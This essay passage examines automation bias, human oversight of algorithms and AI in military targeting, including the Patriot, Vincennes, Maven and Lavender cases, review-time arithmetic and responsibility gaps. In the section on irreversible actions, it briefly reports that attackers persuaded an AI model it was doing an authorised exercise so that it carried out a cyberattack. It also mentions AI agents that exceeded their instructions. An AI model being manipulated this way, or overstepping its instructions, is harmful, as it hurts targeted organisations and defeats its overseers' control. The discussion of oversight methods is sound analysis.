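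Doctors can interpret a case correctly and still follow a machine's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw erroneous risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that tested only how well its doctors read images would not detect these errors.

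The 1990s experiments remain relevant to current AI even though they used far simpler aids, because the experimenters chose when the aids would fail and measured people's attention. Modern systems fail less often and produce more fluent explanations, but neither difference is an obvious reason for people to check them more.

### Overruling a machine that is right

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied deference in a military task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then usually saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly assigned whether the advice was right, and about half of it was. After the algorithm's advice, people with no background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared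 with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people most willing to defer to it. However, changing an answer was often sensible, so these figures measure deference rather than error. The survey dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the algorithm's advice, cadets followed it to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described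 as extensively tested, while the public responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make overruling the machine by far the more common mistake. That figure is probably much too high. They say they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (702 people had five easy rounds each, and 45% of those rounds is about 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant, so someone who kept a right answer after the algorithm confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice.

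The same problem would make people look better at resisting wrong advice than they were, because some had already made the algorithm's mistake and had nothing to change. But it doesn't explain the cadets' advantage. They were more accurate in the practice rounds, so wrong advice presumably contradicted them more often, yet they still changed their answers to match it less often. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference but acknowledge that their design can't prove it.

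Better evidence on overruling comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of these, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

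The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one of the pooled studies, which used the same interface for several tasks, the AI was right 73% of the time on two of them. People who were 81% accurate at classifying birds reached 90% with its help. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

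This is awkward for human oversight, because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. AI has improved enormously since 2023, so a human veto probably now lowers average accuracy on more tasks, though the old averages can't show how large the loss would be today. Average accuracy also gives no extra weight to disasters. A supervisor who makes many small mistakes may still be worth having if she reliably stops the machine's large ones, but few of these experiments were designed to test whether supervisors do.

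### The Patriot and the Vincennes

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft got no reply from the jet. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

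Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, both blamed excessive trust in the system and poor training. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms.

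The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made a different mistake on 3 July 1988, when they misidentified an airliner that their Aegis system had tracked correctly. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator reported a military code, which investigators thought had come from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, and the crew took the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Some of them then reported that it was descending towards the ship. It did not answer their radio warnings. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

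Kahn and colleagues oversimplify when they cite the case as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. They say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this, but Aegis supplied the height, speed and code, and people decided what the aircraft was. There is little sign that they distrusted the machine. The crew would probably have held fire if it had simply believed its screens, but the Navy's investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led it to distort the data.

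These cases make it hard to recommend either more or less trust in automated systems. The Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had doubted its system more, while the Vincennes crew needed to read its system more carefully. A person could have withheld fire in both cases, so human control was not a safeguard in itself. The crews lacked a quick way to check a particular identification against an independent source.

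People can also mislead one another without any automation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. Ramos authorised fire, the platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close combat, but accepts that an AI system that flagged contradictions between reports might have changed the outcome. The story supports the case for such a system better than the case against machines making lethal decisions, since the human judgment it describes was wrong.

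### Green's case against oversight policies

Many governments have adopted human oversight as their main protection against bad algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 relied on an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

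1. These policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects the public only if people can recognise and correct the algorithm's errors.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably.
4. So the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to the official who signed.

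The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, was imperfect, but allowed its use in sentencing as long as judges exercised discretion. Green worries about this kind of reasoning, and cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often override recommendations to release a defendant and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

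The third premise most needs testing. Green himself mentions an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a program that scores the risk to children. The West Point results also suggest that some groups resist wrong advice much better than others. These exceptions don't justify a policy that assumes every official can resist wrong advice, but they suggest that an agency could find out whether its own staff can.

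In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did much better than people alone, so an imperfectly supervised algorithm may still be better than an unaided official. A defender of oversight could also argue from this that Green sets the wrong standard. The result is a good reason to use some algorithms, but it is a poor defence of the policies, which are meant to protect against the algorithm's errors. Average performance may improve even if many of those errors go uncaught.

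Green also uses "oversight" narrowly, for human judgment at the moment of a particular decision. Baum and colleagues include setting an agent's rules beforehand and inspecting its records afterwards, and most of Green's evidence doesn't bear on those tasks. His own remedy is closer to this broader kind of oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then win public approval before using it. Institutions can also fail, as NASA's formal reviews did before the Challenger accident. But Green seems right that an agency relying on human supervisors to catch errors should have to show that they do.

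### Which remedies work

Warnings about automation bias help a little. In a further experiment, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, who had to deal with six wrong recommendations and six events that the aid failed to announce. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's recommendations, some that they must, and some also learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. The last group followed wrong advice 43% of the time, compared with 55% for those told that they must verify and 64% for those told that they could. None of the training reduced missed events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is probably right, but the drop from 64% to 43% justifies giving a short explanation.

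Neither adding a second person nor displaying the word "verify" beside every recommendation made a difference to either kind of error. This casts doubt on proposals that depend on reminding people to think. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that passive monitoring is insufficient and call for mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of risk. They are probably right about passive monitoring, but they offer no data on checkpoints, and a checkpoint that only asks for confirmation may work no better than Skitka's "verify" prompt.

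Planting errors is more promising. A manager slips known mistakes into the machine's output, records which ones the supervisor catches, and stops the rest before they do harm. Parasuraman and colleagues' test of a variable routine suggests that visible failures keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Neither result comes from planting errors in a real workplace, and supervisors might learn to spot only the planted kind.

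Planted errors measure a supervisor's attention, even if they don't improve it. If a firm plants 50 wrong payments and the supervisor catches 20, her true catch rate is probably between about 27% and 54%. That range is wide, but it is much better than assuming 100%. Anthropic tested its paid testers this way and found that they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Without the test, the company would have known only that users approved nearly everything.

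A supervisor can also record her own judgment before seeing the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and wrong advice changed far fewer of their answers than it apparently did for the radiologists, who could see the suggested category as they judged. The tasks and people were too different to show that the order of steps was the cause. Recording a judgment first is still a sensible precaution, because it gives her something to compare with the machine's answer. But she must do the whole task herself, which removes most of the saving from automation, and she may cling to a wrong first answer. The method therefore suits a random sample of cases, or a few serious decisions, better than routine work.

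Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did not perform significantly better or worse together when the AI explained its advice or stated how confident it was. They recommend dividing the work instead, so that each does the parts it is better at. Only three of their 106 experiments divided the work this way in advance. The average effect in those three was positive (*g* = 0.22), but so uncertain that the true effect could easily be zero.

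Limiting supervisors' other work has some of the best experimental support for helping people catch errors, although the evidence comes from a small laboratory study. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring caught the automation's failures very efficiently. A hospital could apply this by giving radiologists protected time to check a limited number of AI reports, with no telephone and no other patients. The experiment can't show whether people would stay this attentive for a whole working day, so the hospital would also have to plant errors late in the shift to test this. It might resist paying for these measures, because it probably bought the software to free radiologists for other work.

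## When decisions come faster than people can review them

A hospital can slow down to give its radiologists more time with each image, but armed forces at war often believe they can't wait because a target may move or a missile may land in the meantime. They usually still have a person approve decisions, so the number of approvals is weak evidence of how many decisions anyone examined.

### What a review adds to an approval

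A person can approve a machine's recommendation just by saying yes, but to review it she needs time to examine it, some information that didn't come from the machine, and the practical freedom to refuse. An officer who expects to lose her post for holding up the day's strikes isn't free to refuse, even if her orders give her a veto.

A review can be very short if the information is good. Military Times recounts a case from Kirkuk in 2004, where the American squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he could see the man's face and had the authority to decide. An officer with ten minutes but only a map symbol marked "hostile vehicle" would have been less able to make the right decision.

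### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

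War on the Rocks treats the 86 seconds as the time available for each targeting decision. This would be correct if one person had decided on all the targets in sequence on the day of the strikes, but a headquarters can have many people reviewing targets at once, starting weeks earlier. We can use the strike rate to estimate how much work a review would have taken, but only if we assume a review time for each target.

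| Time spent on each target | Work for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed to finish within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Under 6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | About 167 hours | 7, working round the clock |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42, working round the clock |

Keeping seven reviewers on duty round the clock would take about 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could surely find. Five people working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on every target if they had started a month before the war. The rate therefore doesn't show whether the targets were reviewed carefully or hardly at all.

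### What is known about the Iran targets

Planners had probably identified most of the first day's targets before the operation began. Caine said that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against these targets. He was defending the operation, but the pattern of strikes supports his account. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* cites a military fact sheet that implies only about 250 targets on the second day, if both official totals are close to exact. Park writes in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the first day's strikes came from a long-standing list kept by Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, partly because the list was probably running out and new targets take time to identify and validate.

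The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* describes how a target normally gets from that list to a pilot. Intelligence staff keep a database of possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools and hospitals. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and lawyers advise on the consequences. Planners then combine this work into a war plan, which the operations staff turn into orders, typically for two days ahead. In both the American and Israeli forces, a person approves each target except in extreme circumstances, such as air defence against many incoming missiles.

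Early planning gives reviewers more time, but the information can go out of date in the meantime, as it had for the school at Minab that American missiles hit on the first day. The last checks before the strikes were apparently hurried. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, the demand for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets and checking them against the operation's aims. Before this attack, they did much of that work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and weapons.

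Software like this also reduces the number of people who handle each target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of army exercises in which a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff. Twenty people dividing up 1,000 targets could still spend ten minutes on each in a little over eight hours, but only if they did nothing else. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. The exercise doesn't show this, because it compared the cells' output but not their error rates.

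The Pentagon has not released its investigation, and neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spent on each target is public. The best staffing figures are for Central Command's civilian-harm team, whose work includes mapping where civilians are and proposing less risky ways to strike. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth's cuts reduced the team from ten people to one, though The Economist reported in March that it was at a third of its former size. One specialist would need about 21 eight-hour days to spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. Review by this team was never mandatory, but it had become routine in recent years.

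Reviewers also seem to have lacked independent information. The officials said some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. If the staff relied on Maven for this check and Maven wasn't doing it, several people could handle a target without anyone asking how old the evidence was. A person familiar with the software said Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies.

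A House bill introduced in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when the software has misread a recent image. It would help little if the other source were a ten-year-old database entry, which could itself be out of date. The rule would be stronger if it also set a maximum age for the evidence.

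There is less evidence about whether reviewers could refuse. The Economist quotes a former American commander as saying that a lawyer explains the consequences of a strike and the commander decides, so the lawyers have no veto. Caine also read out President Trump's order to begin, which included the words "No aborts". That order was about the whole operation, and there is little reason to read it as forbidding anyone to remove a doubtful building from the list, though it can't have made removing one easier.

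RTÉ reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but a person could give final approval without having reviewed the target.

### What Lavender's reviewers reportedly checked

The most detailed public account of approval without review is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli officers. *‘Lavender’* reported that the army had used the system of that name to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without requiring them to check why it had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence (quoted in Longreads, 2024). One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp"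 and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors.

The Guardian's own report put the number of potential targets at 37,000, according to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*. If the error rate of about 10 percent held across that list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. An officer who checked only whether a target was male could catch women listed by mistake, but not men. Longer reviews would have helped only if officers used the time to look at the intelligence. The army could probably have managed this, because 26 officers working eight hours a day could have reviewed all 37,000 names within a month, at ten minutes each.

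The army disputes the account and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports. It said that under its rules "analysts must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Nover notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The officers' account could still be true despite the rule, since analysts can be required to check a target independently and spend only 20 seconds doing so.

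Little has emerged since then to settle the dispute. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 researchers found data that the army had apparently put online by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking the movement of Gaza's population and predicting civilian harm from attacks. This supports the general claim that the army relied on such tools, and the army itself had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly. But neither the data nor the acknowledgement shows how long officers spent on Lavender's targets, so the 20-second and 10% figures still rest on the unnamed officers' accounts.

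An Israeli analyst told The Economist that when strikes killed civilians, analysts would go back to their information and often find that Hamas had once used the building but had since left, and that families had moved in. The army rechecked its targets periodically, but not often enough. An officer who approved such a target after reading the whole file would have made the same mistake.

### What an approval button proves

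In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission took up this problem in Congress at a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She said AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

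Her claim is about proof. A record that an officer pressed the button at 4:12 shows that the officer approved the target, but not whether the officer studied it for an hour or never looked at it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International similarly said that a faster process makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised judgment. Neither witness showed that reviewers of the Iran targets had failed to exercise judgment, and nobody outside the Pentagon has the records to tell whether they did.

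The witnesses mostly asked for better records. Klasing wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI had contributed. Steven Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted the Pentagon to check how accurately its strikes had hit the intended kind of target. He also cautioned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images. The ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct how a recommendation came about. The Pentagon may be losing its ability to keep such records and make such checks. Its inspector general found in May that funding for a civilian-harm data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

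Better records could include how long a reviewer had the file open, which sources she consulted and how many targets she refused. A reviewer who refuses nothing in 1,000 cases may not be reading them, though she may also have received a list with very few errors. Adding a few false targets, with a block on striking them, would help show which explanation is right.

### Setting the limits in advance

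If people can't keep up during the fighting, they can make more of the decisions beforehand. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Michael Carey argues that human approval of every attack can't be the main safeguard in a war like Ukraine's, where jamming cuts operators' links to their weapons and some operators must supervise more attacks than they can review. He proposes that commanders divide a map of the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each one, and set how much autonomy a weapon may have there and for how long. Testers would certify each weapon for particular kinds of target.

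A drone certified to attack armoured vehicles might be allowed to act alone until noon in a map cell with no civilians or friendly troops. If it crossed into a cell with a hospital, it would need a higher certification or a person's approval. It could follow these rules without a radio link, because it would carry the map and a clock, and it would switch to its most restrictive mode when the time ran out. After a bad strike, investigators could ask who had rated the cell and whether the rating was right at the time. These questions are much easier to answer than whether an officer actually considered the strike during a 20-second approval.

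Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a document for commanding machines that is modelled on patients' advance directives. It would record what the system can do, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. Before signing it, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers and engineers. The simulations would slow down fast systems, such as those that counter cyberattacks, so that people could follow each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as underwater drones that do nothing for days.

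But conditions change after the commander signs. People fleeing a village can walk into an empty cell at ten o'clock, and a drone without a link will treat the cell as empty until noon. Carey concedes that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves is "the real work". Shorter time limits would help, but they would again require decisions faster than people can review them. If a sector has 400 cells and each rating lasts two hours, the staff must make 4,800 ratings a day, or one every 18 seconds. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI, with people making the final decision on each cell, but those people could end up approving ratings as quickly as others now approve targets.

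Devitt acknowledges a similar weakness in her medical model. Patients' directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter to them, partly because their condition changes so quickly. She answers that a machine can be limited to a few functions and won't change its mind. This helps in an underwater survey, where little else changes either, but it helps less in a town, and less still if the weapon keeps learning after its release. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that a certificate for such a weapon describes how it behaved when tested, and it may behave differently later.

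### Stopping unless someone says yes

Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes another approach, in which a system pauses for a limited period before a high-stakes action and aborts if no authorisation arrives. This reverses the Navy's command by negation, which treats silence as consent. Oktenli wants a separate mechanism outside the AI model to enforce the pause, preferably with hardware the model does not control, so that an enemy can't bypass the pause by deceiving the model.

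For an attack on a building this seems a good default, because the building will usually still be there in an hour. In defence, waiting can kill the people the weapon is supposed to protect. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds. If eight approach together from that distance and an officer needs 15 seconds to authorise each interception, she will need 120 seconds, so some will hit before she finishes. Caine said that American and allied defences had intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles in the first days of the Iran war, so the difficulty is real. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues more generally that restraint which only makes forces slower and more vulnerable may increase the harm.

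Oktenli says he doesn't want to slow machines down to human speed, but his pause does so for the actions that must wait. It also lets the enemy stop an attack by jamming the authorisation. A commander therefore has to choose the default for each task by asking which mistake would be worse. Even for defence, the right default isn't always to fire. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had mistaken it for a missile, and a pause might have saved two lives, but if the missile had been real, more people might have died because of the delay.

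### Keeping approval for what cannot be undone

Oktenli also wants the level of approval to depend on the stakes. A system could collect more sensor data or change its position by itself, but it would need a person's approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm, such as one near protected civilian infrastructure. People could then spend more time on the riskiest strikes. If staff gave an hour each to the 100 most dangerous of 1,000 targets and four minutes to each of the others, they would need 160 hours, slightly less than if they gave every target ten minutes.

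However, somebody has to pick the 100, and will probably use the same database that the review is supposed to check. A school that the database lists as a barracks would get only four minutes of review. Fully reviewing a random sample of the other 900 would catch a few such errors and show whether the sorting could be trusted.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look harmless. Oktenli gives the example of a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded an AI model that it was carrying out an authorised defensive exercise, and the model did most of the work in attacking about 30 organisations. Scanning a network or testing a password can be ordinary security work, so checking each step separately might have revealed no reason to refuse.

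Targeting can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a system moves a drone to follow a van, labels the van as a supply vehicle, links it to a house where it stops each night and ranks the house above other targets. Every step is reversible, so none requires human approval. The officer first sees the case when the system requests permission to strike the house. By then, if the system was wrong about the van, that one mistake looks like several pieces of evidence that agree. War on the Rocks calls a related problem the "triage trap", in which the software determines which options a commander sees.

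The officer could instead review the whole sequence, starting with the evidence about the van. People may be better at this than at approving single steps, since Anthropic's programming users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of plans. However, reviewing a plan helps only while the system follows it. Oktenli describes agents that make hundreds of small decisions a minute, so five minutes after approving a plan, an officer may have read very little of what the system is doing.

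## Who answers for harm done under delegated authority

If an autonomous system kills a family by mistake while carrying out a plan that an officer approved, her army's rules will probably hold her accountable, even if she saw little or none of what it did. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether that would be fair, while courts and investigators have had to deal with real cases.

### The responsibility gap

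In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, nobody has enough control over it to be responsible for what it does. The maker of an ordinary lift answers for a faulty brake because its engineers decided how the lift would behave, and a user answers for misusing the lift because she knows what the buttons do. If a machine changes its own rules from experience, its engineers no longer decide how it behaves and its user can no longer predict what it will do.

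Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered who could be blamed. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The commander sent the aircraft out but left the choice of target to the machine. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer.

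In this debate, a person is responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame her for it. Put together, the two papers give an argument with five steps:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. When a machine learns or picks its own targets, no programmer, manufacturer or commander has enough of both.
3. Blaming the machine makes no sense.
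4. So there are some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.
5. It is wrong to fight with weapons that kill people in this way.

The last step comes from Sparrow. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) lists many scholars who share the worry but found little empirical research to support it.

Johannes Himmelreich disputed the second step in 2019. He argued that commanders do have control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that a superior can be morally responsible because she is in command. A general who sends a platoon into a village doesn't choose where each soldier aims either, but few people would say she has no control over what happens there. The argument works well for the decision to send the weapon but less well for a particular death, because a commander who decides whether to launch a drone has little say over which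 truck it hits. Her responsibility for that death therefore depends largely on what she could have foreseen.

Someone who deploys an AI agent could usually have foreseen enough to be answerable for the harm it does. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it happens. Developers have published incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, so a company that deploys one can hardly claim that it never thought of such harm. On this view, the agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. That seems right morally as well as legally. Someone who releases a machine knowing that she can't predict it has chosen to risk other people's safety, though she may deserve less blame than someone who intended the harm.

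In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard objects to the first step. He describes responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. After an accident, we can ask a company to explain itself, judge what the accident reveals about its priorities, and make it pay compensation. Each of these requires a different degree of prior control. Tigard is right that the practices differ, but a family that has received an explanation and compensation may still want to know whether anyone did wrong. Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), would say the family is right to ask. She understands responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those it affects, and criticises the debate for narrowing to legal compliance.

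The third step has few opponents, because of the accountability asymmetry that DeBardeleben describes: an AI system has nothing to lose.

In 2022, Peter Königs questioned the rest of the argument, asking its defenders to say exactly when a responsibility gap arises and why it matters. People already live with harms for which nobody is to blame, such as a crash after a sound tyre bursts. And if an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, giving it up because nobody was to blame for some of the remaining deaths would mean more civilian deaths. This is a strong reply to Sparrow, as long as the absence of blame doesn't make armies and companies careless.

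Settling in advance who will answer for harm is one way to keep people careful when they delegate. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of high enough standing could agree to be responsible for whatever a military robot does, even if nothing but this agreement connects her to the harm. Organisations can likewise agree in advance to pay for harm. Britain's law on self-driving cars requires a company to take responsibility for the driving before the car goes on the road. Such arrangements give victims someone to claim from and give the company a reason to prevent accidents, but they probably can't make anyone guilty. If a general signs for 10,000 drones and one of them fails in a way that no test could have revealed, she owes an explanation and should perhaps give up her post, but signing didn't make her a wrongdoer.

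A complete responsibility gap therefore seems rarer than Matthias and Sparrow feared. More often, many people each had a little control and a little knowledge, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

### Command responsibility

Under the international law doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally liable for her subordinates' war crimes if she had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions set out the duties behind the doctrine. The statute of the International Criminal Court words the knowledge requirement a little differently, covering a military commander who "should have known" about the crimes.

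Effective control means the actual ability to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, so courts consider a commander's real authority rather than her formal authority. Suppose a colonel hears from two officers that one of her patrols has been shooting prisoners. She could arrest the soldiers, but she does nothing, and the next day the patrol shoots more. She is liable even though she never ordered the shootings.

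Suppose the automatic gun at the air base shoots down an air ambulance because its software mistook the helicopter for a drone. The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and war crimes require a guilty state of mind, which software isn't known to have. The commander probably had no warning of a first malfunction. She can't punish the gun, and repairing it may be the manufacturer's job. By the second such accident she certainly has reason to know of the danger, and if she leaves the gun on automatic, a prosecutor could charge her with an offence of her own, not a subordinate's. But the prosecutor would have to prove what she knew or recklessly ignored, and an honest mistake would usually not be enough.

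The same leniency also protects people whose mistakes don't involve autonomous weapons. After American pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Air Force tried one officer, and the court-martial acquitted him. Military justice has long punished cruelty much more readily than error, so part of the accountability gap that seems to come from machines existed before them.

Other rules of war also assume that a person is in command. In *Command in the Age of Autonomy*, Massingham, McKenzie and Liivoja point out that a ship counts as a warship only if a commissioned officer commands it, and that a similar rule applies to military aircraft. They argue that a craft so autonomous that no member of the armed forces commands it would lose this status and the legal right to take part in hostilities. Navies therefore have a good reason to keep a commander for every robotic vessel.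 But that commander may be able to do little, since several armed forces already include preprogrammed aircraft in their definitions without stating any limit to their autonomy.

A commander who is clearly responsible for a decision can still be poorly placed to answer for it. The Cove describes Australian officers as accountable for AI recommendations that they "neither built nor reviewed" and can't fully audit. It recommends that staff colleges use such cases to teach command responsibility, which would at least help officers understand the responsibility they are accepting.

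### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

The best-known test of her idea is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was hit by an Uber test car while pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer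 was driving. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up too late.

The US National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment and its failure to supervise operators or guard against their complacency. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars. A county prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

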